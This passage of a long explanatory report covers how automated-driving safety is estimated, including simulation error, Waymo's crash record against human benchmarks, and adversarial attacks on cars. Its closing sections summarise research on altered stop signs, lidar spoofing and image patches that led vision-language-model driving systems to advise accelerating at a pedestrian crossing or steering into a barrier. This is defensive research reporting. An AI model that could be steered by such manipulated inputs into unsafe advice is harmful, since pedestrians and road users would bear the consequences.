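The standard deviations in the table combine three sources of error. The 63 hours may contain unusually many or few scenarios of a type, the recordings may misrepresent how the parameters vary, and the number of simulations is limited. To measure the effect of having few recordings, de Gelder and Op den Camp use bootstrapping. They draw 1,300 braking scenarios at random from the 1,300 recorded ones, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and recalculate the crash probability. They repeat this 1,000 times and measure how much it varies. They don't need to run new simulations because they can reweight the existing ones.

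For the braking scenarios, the limited amount of recorded driving caused an error 11 times as large as the limited number of simulations did, so running more simulations would have barely improved the estimate. Shortly before the 37th hour of recording, a driver travelling at 100 km/h approached a vehicle moving at 41 km/h, and adding this one case produced a visible peak in the estimated risk of approaching slower vehicles. Most simulated crashes occur at such extreme values, which short recordings contain least often.

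According to the abstract of the 2023 paper, the method makes it possible to claim "with 95% certainty" that the fatality rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour. This illustrates the form a result could take. The case study does not calculate deaths, and its data would be far too limited to support such a claim.

A bound of this kind adds a margin to the estimate. If the error follows a normal distribution, the 95% upper limit for the braking scenarios is 0.151 + 1.645 × 0.033, or about 0.205 crashes per hour. To support the claim in the abstract, the estimated deaths from all scenario types in the ODD, plus the margin, would have to stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is a little over a third of the human rate at Kalra and Paddock's assumed average speed of 25 mph. Proving it by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. De Gelder and Op den Camp expect that their method would need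 several orders of magnitude more data than they had, but developers can at least use it to decide whether to work next on recordings or on simulations.

### Missed failures and unstable weights

Importance sampling works best when testers already know roughly where the system fails. In the example with three outcomes, suppose the car also crashes in 1% of the cut-ins with plenty of room, perhaps because it sometimes misjudges the other vehicle's width. This doubles the true crash rate to 0.02%. With the shares in the table, the tester would run 100 of these cut-ins and probably see at least one crash. But a tester who considers them harmless might include them in only 0.01% of the tests, which raises their weight to 100.

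In 999 out of 1,000 such test programmes, each with 1,000 tests, no crash of this type occurs and the estimate stays near 0.01%, half the true value. In the remaining programme, one crash adds 100 / 1,000 = 10% to the estimate, making it about 500 times too high. The method is unbiased because the average over all the programmes is correct, but hardly any single estimate is close to the true value. In the 999 programmes, the underestimate can't be detected from the calculated error, which depends only on the crashes that happened.

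The Michigan network always leaves a probability of at least 0.1% for the manoeuvres that the separate calculation does not rank as most dangerous. This keeps the estimate unbiased, but a crash after one of those manoeuvres can count about 1,000 times as much as a crash in natural traffic. In the 2026 method, Liu and colleagues estimate how dangerous a manoeuvre is with a model of a human driver as a stand-in for the ADS. A learned system may fail where a human would have no difficulty, and the method would then not deliberately make that situation more frequent in the test traffic.

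TNO's selection of 200 critical scenarios has a similar weakness when a failure begins while the time to collision is still long. Op den Camp and colleagues warn in general against testing only situations that look critical, because a situation that is routine for one system can be critical for another.

Testers can limit the importance weights by drawing some of their tests from natural traffic. If a tenth come from there, no weight can exceed 10, although the tests may still miss a rare failure. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops an estimator for safety-critical systems in general, with guarantees for a finite number of samples. It also points out that programs that search for individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures.

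### Situations missing from the data

Neither method can estimate the risk of something missing from its simulation. Feng and colleagues modelled moving vehicles and the shape of the road, and left weather, temporary changes to the road and other conditions to future work. Their simulation therefore has no flooded lane and no row of cones across a freeway, so handling both badly would not raise a car's estimated crash rate. In TNO's sum, a missing scenario type contributes zero. The same is true of a deliberate attack, whose frequency testers cannot estimate from ordinary traffic data.

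In their 2023 paper, De Gelder and colleagues mention an existing list of 67 scenario types as a starting point but consider it an open question how many an ADS needs. They compare this with the problem in ecology of estimating how many species exist when researchers have observed only some of them. With a good estimate, testers would know roughly how many types they had missed, but not how dangerous those types are.

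Recordings can also misrepresent the situations they do contain. TNO's 63 hours come from one route, in daylight and good weather. The number of scenarios per hour varied more than if they occurred independently at a constant rate, which suggests that the frequency depends on the road, the driver and the time of day. In a larger TNO dataset, cut-ins were about equally frequent in the Netherlands and Germany, at 63 and 64 per 1,000 kilometres, but the most common gap was 0.65 seconds in the Netherlands and 0.85 in Germany. Op den Camp and colleagues caution that they had only 161 German cut-ins, so the difference may not be real. If it is, a risk estimate based on German data would be too low for the Netherlands.

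### Comparing simulation with reality

Even a complete list of situations is of limited use if simulated road users and sensors behave unlike real ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between something observed in simulation and its real counterpart. One experiment can combine simulated and real elements, as when a real Lincoln drives among virtual cars. Simulators can give different outcomes when testers repeat the same test, which makes the gap harder to measure.

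The Michigan group has compared its simulated traffic with crash records. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, a learned traffic model produced 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per kilometre at one roundabout, compared with 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ in reality, and also reproduced the mix of crash types and severities. In the 2026 study, the simulated crash rate at Mcity was 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ on Michigan's roads. Both simulated rates were within about 3% of the real ones, which is impressive for such rare events.

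However, the 2026 agreement comes partly from tuning. Liu and colleagues let each simulated driver occasionally overlook one of the six nearest vehicles, then adjusted the probabilities of these errors over several rounds until the simulated crash types matched the real ones. The close match therefore mainly shows that the adjustment worked. Crash records are also incomplete, as Kalra and Paddock noted, so a simulator can reproduce them accurately and still have too few crashes. Above all, the comparison covers crashes between human drivers. It does not test whether people would respond the same way to an automated car, for instance if they learned that it always gives way.

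The sensors are a larger omission. Liu and colleagues name the realism of sensor inputs as one of the two main sources of the gap. Autoware crashed on the real track in ways consistent with the simulation, but in both tests it received object positions directly. The group also tested a Tesla Model 3 that relied on its own sensors. It passed all ten cases with a dummy car or a dummy child, but there was no matching simulation to compare the results with.

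*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared pure software simulation, a real vehicle connected to a simulator, mixed reality that combined real and virtual surroundings, and fully real tests. The first two simplified how the vehicle moves and what it senses, while mixed reality came closer to real perception. Some failures appeared in one kind of test but not in another. Simulation may therefore produce crashes that are artefacts of the simulator and miss failures that occur only with real sensors.

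In the survey behind *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), about 30% of participants complained that simulation was not dynamic enough. But most practitioners still relied on it for closed-loop tests before going on the road, because physical tests cost too much.

Leaving out sensing and recognition errors can make a simulation's risk estimate much too low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car with perfect information about its surroundings crashes once in 10 million miles, and that its real sensors and recognition software cause one further crash per million miles. A simulation that supplies exact positions will then give a rate 11 times too low. Running it ten times as long would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. TNO's uncertainty calculation has the same limit. De Gelder and Op den Camp state that it covers the amount of data and the number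 of simulations but not errors in the simulation models.

The most direct check of the simulator would compare the simulated crash rate of an ADS with its real one, but measuring the real rate requires driving the long distances that simulation is supposed to replace. Before release, developers can compare only more frequent events, such as hard braking, near misses and recognition errors. Good agreement on these events makes the simulator more credible, but rare crashes may have different causes.

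## Waymo's 271 million miles: what a fleet's crash record shows

Simulated crash rates are hard to check because measuring real crash rates requires a very large number of miles, but Waymo's fleet has now driven far enough to measure the rates of several kinds of crash. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its Safety Impact website, Waymo compares their crashes with the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

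| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.032) | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo publishes the rates, the percentages and the differences in crash numbers, and the counts can be calculated from these. It shows its intervals only on charts, so the intervals in the table come from applying its stated method to the counts. The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, but much weaker evidence about deaths.

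### How Waymo builds the comparison

NHTSA's Standing General Order has required operators to report crashes since 2021. For most of that time, they had to report any contact that caused damage, while human drivers often settle minor damage, such as a scratched bumper, without reporting it. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo analysed for severity, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore compares its cars with human drivers only on injuries and airbag deployments, which both sets of records capture fairly well. It counts a crash regardless of who caused it or whether the injured person was in its car.

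Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police databases also leave out vehicles that weren't touched. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one such crash from October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right lane for more than two minutes. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The human benchmark also omits such cases, but the omission may favor a car that tends to stop in awkward places more than it favors an average driver.

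The figures for human drivers come from police records, which miss many crashes. Waymo uses an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the recorded rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the human injury crash rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't correct the rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries. Some of those probably go unreported too, which would make human drivers look slightly safer in the comparison than they are.

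Waymo also has to count crashes the same way for its cars and for human drivers. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi's record is like one driver's, so the human benchmark counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The two rates are easy to confuse, and using the crash rate makes human drivers look almost twice as safe. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

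Finally, Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive. As an invented example, suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles in a city's centre and twice in its suburbs. If they drive a quarter of their miles in the centre, they average three crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that drives three quarters of its miles there should be compared with five, the rate human drivers would have with the same mix of places. Waymo makes this adjustment for small map cells within each area, then combines the areas in proportion to its mileage.

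The published figures for any-injury crashes are enough to reproduce the last step by hand.

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Human rate per million miles | Expected crashes | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 180 | 52 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 6.71 | 553 | 55 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 167 | 58 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 68 | 11 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 56 | 7 |
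| Total | 271.3 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 |

Waymo had 183 crashes in 271.3 million miles, or 0.67 per million miles. At the human benchmark rate, 1,024 crashes would be expected over the same distance, so the reduction is 82%. The San Francisco Bay Area accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the expected crashes, so the overall result depends heavily on the benchmark there. If the true human rate there were half the benchmark, the reduction would be about 76%.

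To calculate the intervals, Waymo uses the exact Poisson method. For the three serious crashes, the upper limit is the average number m at which a fleet would have three or fewer crashes only 2.5% of the time:

e^(−m) (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6) = 0.025

This gives an upper limit of m ≈ 8.77 crashes, or 0.032 per million miles. The lower limit is 0.62 crashes, or 0.002 per million miles, the average at which three or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time. Even the upper limit is only 15% of the human rate, so the evidence for a large reduction is good even with only three crashes. The interval accounts for chance but not for a wrong benchmark, and it assumes that crashes happen independently. That assumption is more plausible for collisions with unrelated drivers than it was for the construction zones that several Waymo cars entered on the same day.

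### Two other ways of counting

The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared crash rates without correcting for unreported crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that operators filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it, and at least two of the three had to agree. Of 736 crashes, they judged that 159 were or might be worth reporting, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars.

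This gave Waymo 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. The reduction for crashes with injuries was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The researchers' judgements of which crashes were reportable are subjective, but they were probably roughly right, because police involvement was noted in 68% of the crashes they considered reportable and in only 16% of the others.

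The two analyses differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo's analysis shows its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, and the IIHS study shows one of its smallest reductions in crashes of all kinds, 35%. This may be partly because California's police records systematically lack crashes without injuries, as Waymo (2025) notes. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS figures give a reduction of 76%. The benchmarks also differ widely, with human drivers around San Francisco having 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's analysis. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains about 40% of the difference, since its figure would be about 4.6 without the correction. Most of the rest presumably comes from location, because Teoh and colleagues used an average for the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the parts where its cars drive most. Waymo's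 weighting makes more sense for a fleet concentrated in the city, but the size of the reduction can depend heavily on this adjustment. The IIHS result is reassuring because it shows a large reduction without the adjustment.

Insurance claims allow a comparison that doesn't rely on police records. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, in which other people seek compensation from the insured party. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers, and no injury claims. A later study covered about 25 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises its results as 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to drivers of recent models, so newer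 safety equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage.

Insurance claims reflect responsibility better than crash counts do, and Waymo points to them when asked why it does not publish who was at fault. But Waymo took part in the claims research, and Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations because so much of the data comes from the company or its partners. Even the IIHS study takes Waymo's mileage from a paper by Waymo's researchers. Outsiders can at least check the crashes, since Waymo publishes a list of them with their federal report numbers. In January 2025, Waymo corrected eight entries it had wrongly marked as having no reported injury, though the published rates were already correct.

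### Rear-end crashes and mistakes about stopping

Waymo's reductions vary a great deal by type of crash. These are its figures for crashes with any injury.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
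| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end crashes. Without them, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 89%. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. The 40% figure is based on 13 crashes, so the whole difference could be due to chance. A driving system has limited influence over a distracted driver behind it, even though it can keep a safe distance from the car in front.

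Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reached a similar result for all US operators without using mileage. When human drivers rear-end each other, the numbers of striking and struck vehicles are equal. In the more serious crashes from 2021 to 2024, driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle only 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path also made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. These comparisons don't show how often a fleet crashes, but they agree with Waymo's figures on the types of crashes in which its cars have an advantage.

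A low striking ratio could also result from abrupt braking, which would lead other drivers to hit an automated car more often and make it appear not to be at fault. Jang found no clear sign of this, since driverless cars were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary when hit from behind. Kai Williams of Understanding AI read Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or deployed an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and in 24 more another road user hit it from elsewhere. In a couple of the rear-end crashes, though, the Waymo car may have braked for something that did not exist.

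The remaining crashes include some of Waymo's clearest mistakes, most of which involve stopping. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager opened the door and got out of a car moving at 35 mph. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until rescuers lifted it off. Only one of the 78 crashes involved a moving Waymo car that hit someone and may have been partly to blame. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting a child near a primary school. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into that crash, which IIHS says caused minor injuries.

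Waymo's staff wrote the crash reports, and their wording can influence a reader. Jang had a language model classify the reports' narratives, with instructions to consider only where the vehicles touched. In 26 crashes, the contact data showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang therefore calculated the striking ratio from the contact data instead of the model's classifications.

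Some academic results are less favorable. Jang discusses a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that compared accidents of automated and human-driven vehicles under matched conditions. It found that automated vehicles had fewer accidents in most situations, but about five times as many at dawn or dusk and twice as many when turning. The study covered both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems, which a person has to supervise, so it does not directly contradict Waymo's low rate at intersections.

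### Empty cars

A robotaxi on its way to a passenger has no one inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. In the IIHS study, Waymo's car was empty in 31 of its 64 crashes. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes compared and in 66% of the human-driven ones. Counting only occupied robotaxis raises the driverless figure to 44%. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

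Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment have fallen by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the reduction. But empty cars still lower the injury figures, and nobody can calculate a rate for occupied cars alone because Waymo does not publish its mileage with and without passengers. Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer people at risk benefits the public, unless robotaxis also add traffic.

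### Serious injuries and deaths

With only three serious crashes in the record, a single decision about what to count noticeably affects the result. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report describes an incapacitating injury or a death. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from June 2026 about an SUV that hit a Waymo car at high speed as the Waymo waited at a red light in Scottsdale. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo's percentages imply only one serious crash in the whole Phoenix area, which is probably an earlier fatal crash in Tempe, so the Scottsdale crash appears not to have been counted. The police may have rated the injury as less severe, or Waymo may not have received their report in time. Adding the crash would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%. The overall conclusion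 would still hold, but a few such cases are enough to change the exact figure.

At least three people have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo car.

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles at a traffic light, killing a passenger in one of them. An empty Waymo car was among the six vehicles struck. NBC Bay Area's Shaban reports that it was the first fatal US crash to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and that nobody blamed the Waymo.
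- In Tempe in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car that was slowing to turn, according to Waymo's report as reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. A second car hit the fallen rider, and its driver fled, as Boing Boing (2025) reports from Waymo's account.
- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the path of an empty Waymo car. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that the car had already slowed from 24 mph to about 5 and that police considered nobody at fault.

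The Dallas crash happened after the period that Waymo analysed, and outside the five areas.

Waymo's fleet has driven 271.3 million miles, just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's formula requires without a death. If any death in a crash involving the fleet counts as a failure, Waymo has not passed the test. A test that allowed two deaths from the start would require about 578 million miles. If only deaths that the car caused count, the fleet may have none so far. But the human rate also includes deaths in crashes that another party caused, and those would have to be excluded too, which would lower the rate to beat and increase the required distance.

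Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over Waymo's 271 million miles, while Waymo was involved in two. A fleet with the same true rate as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the result is encouraging but just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The calculation is also rough, because the human data end in 2024, exclude Atlanta and do not reflect where in each city Waymo drives.

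Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistical result on deaths alone, so it groups them with serious injuries. It also cites a simulation of fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The study shows that the software avoids many common human errors, but because it started from crashes caused by people, it provides little evidence about new kinds of error that a learned system might make.

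### A changing fleet on city streets

The record weights all miles equally, although the software changed many times. Waymo's total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so 37% of the distance dates from the first half of 2026. If a new release had doubled the rate of injury crashes for 10 million miles before Waymo withdrew it, it would have added about seven crashes to the 183 injury crashes recorded and lowered the overall reduction from 82% to 81%. The 2025 regression in behavior around school buses is even harder to see in these figures, because no collision was recorded in the school bus incidents.

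Waymo replies that dividing the mileage by software version would leave too few crashes for each version to draw firm conclusions, and that studies of other safety equipment also combine versions. Both points are fair, but a combined record describes the average of past versions, not the next one.

Waymo's service area has also changed. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the company joined up its service area around San Francisco, began serving airports and added Atlanta to the analysis within a few months, while the overall reductions hardly changed. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, whose assessment Waymo quotes there, considers the consistency between cities a reason to trust the conclusions. This consistency is some evidence that the result will carry over to similar places, but none of the five areas has much snow. Waymo also cannot yet adjust for the time of day,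 because it lacks suitable figures for human driving. This may understate Waymo's advantage, because crash rates are higher late at night and the benchmark is too low if robotaxis do an unusually large share of their driving then.

Waymo also limits both its analysis and the human benchmark to surface streets, excluding freeways because it has driven few miles on them so far. The comparison therefore could not have revealed the problem with closed lanes that led to California's freeway ban.

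Safety advocates object that a crash record omits other kinds of harm. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) mentions a driverless car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Such delays rarely appear in the federal data, even when they could lead to a death.

The right standard is also disputed. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it does not by itself make a fleet safe. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive drivers cover. In its simulations, it instead uses a model of an attentive driver. Waymo uses separate release criteria to decide whether its cars are safe enough, and does not present the crash record as proof that they are.

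### What other operators publish

Waymo is the only US operator for which this comparison is possible. All US operators must report crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) states that only Waymo provides its driverless miles voluntarily. In November 2026, Jang still described mileage as available for only a few operators.

Tesla discloses the least about its crashes. It reported two with injuries in July 2025 and none between August and the following March, but according to Understanding AI, it removes almost all the important information from its reports, including the description of what happened. Without the descriptions or the mileage, readers can't tell whether the months without injuries reflect careful driving or little driving. Zoox reported five injury crashes in about the same period and May Mobility reported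 two, and both leave their descriptions readable. In one of May Mobility's crashes, the safety driver had fallen asleep with a hand on the steering wheel, which kept the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant.

The Chinese operator Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, but China's government publishes no crash data to compare with that mileage. Steven Shladover, a Berkeley researcher quoted in Understanding AI, says that censors remove posts about automated cars crashing.

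Since June 2025, NHTSA has required fewer reports of minor damage. An operator must report any damage if its car hits something, but only damage above $1,000 if another vehicle hits its car. The change makes the US data easier to handle, but it ended one of Waymo's comparisons because no human crash record follows such a rule. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised driving separated, so that researchers can calculate rates for every company without reading each report.

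## Altered signs and false sensor signals: when someone looks for the failures

A fleet's crash record reflects the situations its cars happened to meet. Residual risk is an average that similarly weights each failure by how often its situation occurs in normal use (the operational profile). An attacker can choose the situation, and so can repeatedly cause a failure that is too rare in normal use to affect the average.

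Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet goes through 100 million scenarios a year and fails in 100 of them, or one per million. Its cars also always fail in one other situation, which arises by chance once in a billion scenarios, or about once in ten years. This situation adds 0.1% to the failure rate, and a test of 3 million scenarios drawn from ordinary traffic would have a 0.3% chance of including it. If someone learns how to create the situation and does so 50 times in a year, the fleet has 50 extra failures that year instead of an average of 0.1, although its software is the same and the original estimate was correct for ordinary traffic.

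In Zhao and colleagues' formula for the failure rate, an attacker raises Op(x), the probability of a scenario, where the system already fails (I(x) = 1). The expected number of failures from attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt works. Experiments can measure that chance, but ordinary traffic data contain no information about the number of attempts. Past attacks are also a poor guide to future ones, because an attacker can respond to a repair by looking for another weakness. One of Adams's 5,000-year bugs may not be worth repairing if only chance can trigger it, but it is as useful as a frequent bug to an attacker who can trigger it at will.

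### Stop signs in the laboratory

In the best-known early experiment, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) altered a real stop sign so that a neural network would classify it as a different sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*). The network gave the intended wrong label in 100% of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames recorded from a moving vehicle.

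That network was a classifier, which labels a picture of a sign. A car also needs a detector, which finds signs in the whole camera image. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) replied to the first version of the work. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) still described such signs as harmless to detectors, and added that automated vehicles use detectors more often than classifiers.

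Later experiments did fool detectors. But *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that only two of them included a commercial car, and each of those tested a single car model.

### Four commercial car models

At the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang and colleagues presented tests of four car models from 2023 and 2024. All four are driver-assistance cars that show recognised signs to a human driver, so none is an ADS. To protect the manufacturers, the researchers name five candidate models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but don't say which four they tested.

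The researchers concentrated on hiding attacks, which try to make a car miss a real sign, and reproduced three published ones. Because the cars' software is secret, they prepared the altered signs using public research networks and then tested whether the signs also worked on the cars. Two cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs; one of these cars could recognise both. Three attacks, two research networks and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations, and the researchers tried each one three times.

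The attack worked every time in two of the 30 combinations and never in the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6 in 90, or 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks carried over to other networks. Both successful combinations involved stop signs on the same car model, which still recognised every altered speed limit sign.

The published rates were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. One of the two successful combinations used an attack that had carried over only 18.9% of the time in its original paper. The attack with the best published rate, 89.8%, failed on all four models.

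Three attempts per combination are too few to prove that a car is immune. If attempts are independent, an attack that works 63% of the time will still fail all three times in 5% of cases. The overall rate is better supported because it rests on 90 attempts. Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of US cars with sign recognition sold in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, while they tested one model from each of four.

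### How memory changes the result

To look for an explanation, Wang and colleagues showed each car an unaltered sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four models kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, however long that took.

A hiding attack on such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, because one correct recognition is enough. A fake sign has to succeed only once. If an attack works with probability x at each of m separate moments, the chances of success are

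hiding a real sign: xᵐ

faking a sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 50% and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking succeeds 97% of the time. Earlier papers averaged the success rate over all video frames, which would give 50% in both cases.

The researchers recalculated the success of the three hiding attacks with a fuller version of this formula. The first three rows below cover each attack on the research network it was designed for, and the last row gives the average when all three were used on six other networks.

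| Hiding attack | Average over frames | Allowing for memory |
|---|---|---|
| First | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Second | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Third | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| All three, on other networks | 39.1% | 12.6% |

The last figure is much closer to the 6.67% measured on the cars, which supports memory as part of the explanation. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one model without it also resisted every attack, and the one model that the attacks fooled had it. Wang and colleagues call memory "one potential major factor" and could not examine the closed software for other factors. They ruled out stored maps as the reason for the failures, since no map contained their temporary signs.

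The formula also treats successive moments as independent. If an attack that works at one moment is likely to work at the next, hiding a sign is easier than the formula predicts. The tests may also understate the danger at normal speeds, because they took place on a car park roof with a 5 mph limit. At that speed, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign, compared with about two seconds at 30 mph, so it has more chances to recognise the sign.

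Wang told UC Irvine (2025) that memory also makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". For one published method, the calculated success rate on other networks was 64.2% for fake signs and 12.4% for hidden ones. Those figures come from research networks, and the team did not test fake signs on the four cars. Stopping for a fake sign is usually less dangerous than missing a real one at a junction, but an unexpected stop can still lead to a rear-end crash.

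### False lidar signals

Because a lidar times the return of its laser pulses, false light signals can make it record wrong distances. This can remove a real object from the data or insert one that does not exist. In work from 2024, a team led by Takami Sato examined nine commercial lidars and found weaknesses in both older and newer generations, as Bell reports for UC Irvine.

Most earlier experiments of this kind used stationary or very slow targets. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested a car with a roof-mounted lidar at up to 60 km/h on a closed private road. The car approached a pedestrian standing beside the lane. At 60 km/h, the attack kept the detection software from finding the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. That is roughly the braking distance at this speed,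 excluding reaction time.

The researchers repeated the test with another lidar, which had a feature for recognising its own pulses. At 60 km/h, a modified attack succeeded every time at distances above 40 metres, 87% of the time between 30 and 40 metres, and 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. The 50% figure is not evidence of an effect, because the software missed the pedestrian about half the time at that distance even without an attack. Between 30 and 40 metres, it missed the pedestrian 47% of the time without an attack, so the attack made a real difference there, though a smaller one than the 87% success rate suggests.

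No ADS was controlling the car in these tests. In a separate experiment at lower speeds, the team used a vehicle driven by Autoware, the open-source software that the Michigan researchers also tested. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable dummy car. When the attack removed the dummy from the lidar data, the vehicle drove into it at no more than 5 km/h. A false wall made the vehicle stop from 15 km/h and remain stationary while the attack lasted.

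Sato and colleagues consider similar crashes at high speed very likely, but they infer this by combining an attack on a fast car with a crash of a slow one. Autoware is also a weak substitute for a commercial robotaxi, and its newer version crashed often in the Michigan simulation even without an attacker. The researchers acknowledge that companies such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures, and they informed several companies before publishing.

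### Driving systems that use language models

Some recent research systems describe a traffic scene in words and use the description to choose a manoeuvre. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three such systems in a driving simulator. They placed manipulated images beside the road to try to provoke unsafe advice in two situations. They wanted the systems to advise accelerating while a pedestrian was on a crossing, and turning towards a concrete barrier along a highway.

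The three models gave that advice in 73.5% to 76.0% of the video frames. Without the manipulated images, they gave inappropriate advice in 3.8% to 6.3%. The manipulated images also reduced the share of scene descriptions that mentioned the pedestrian from around 90% or more to between 21% and 48%.

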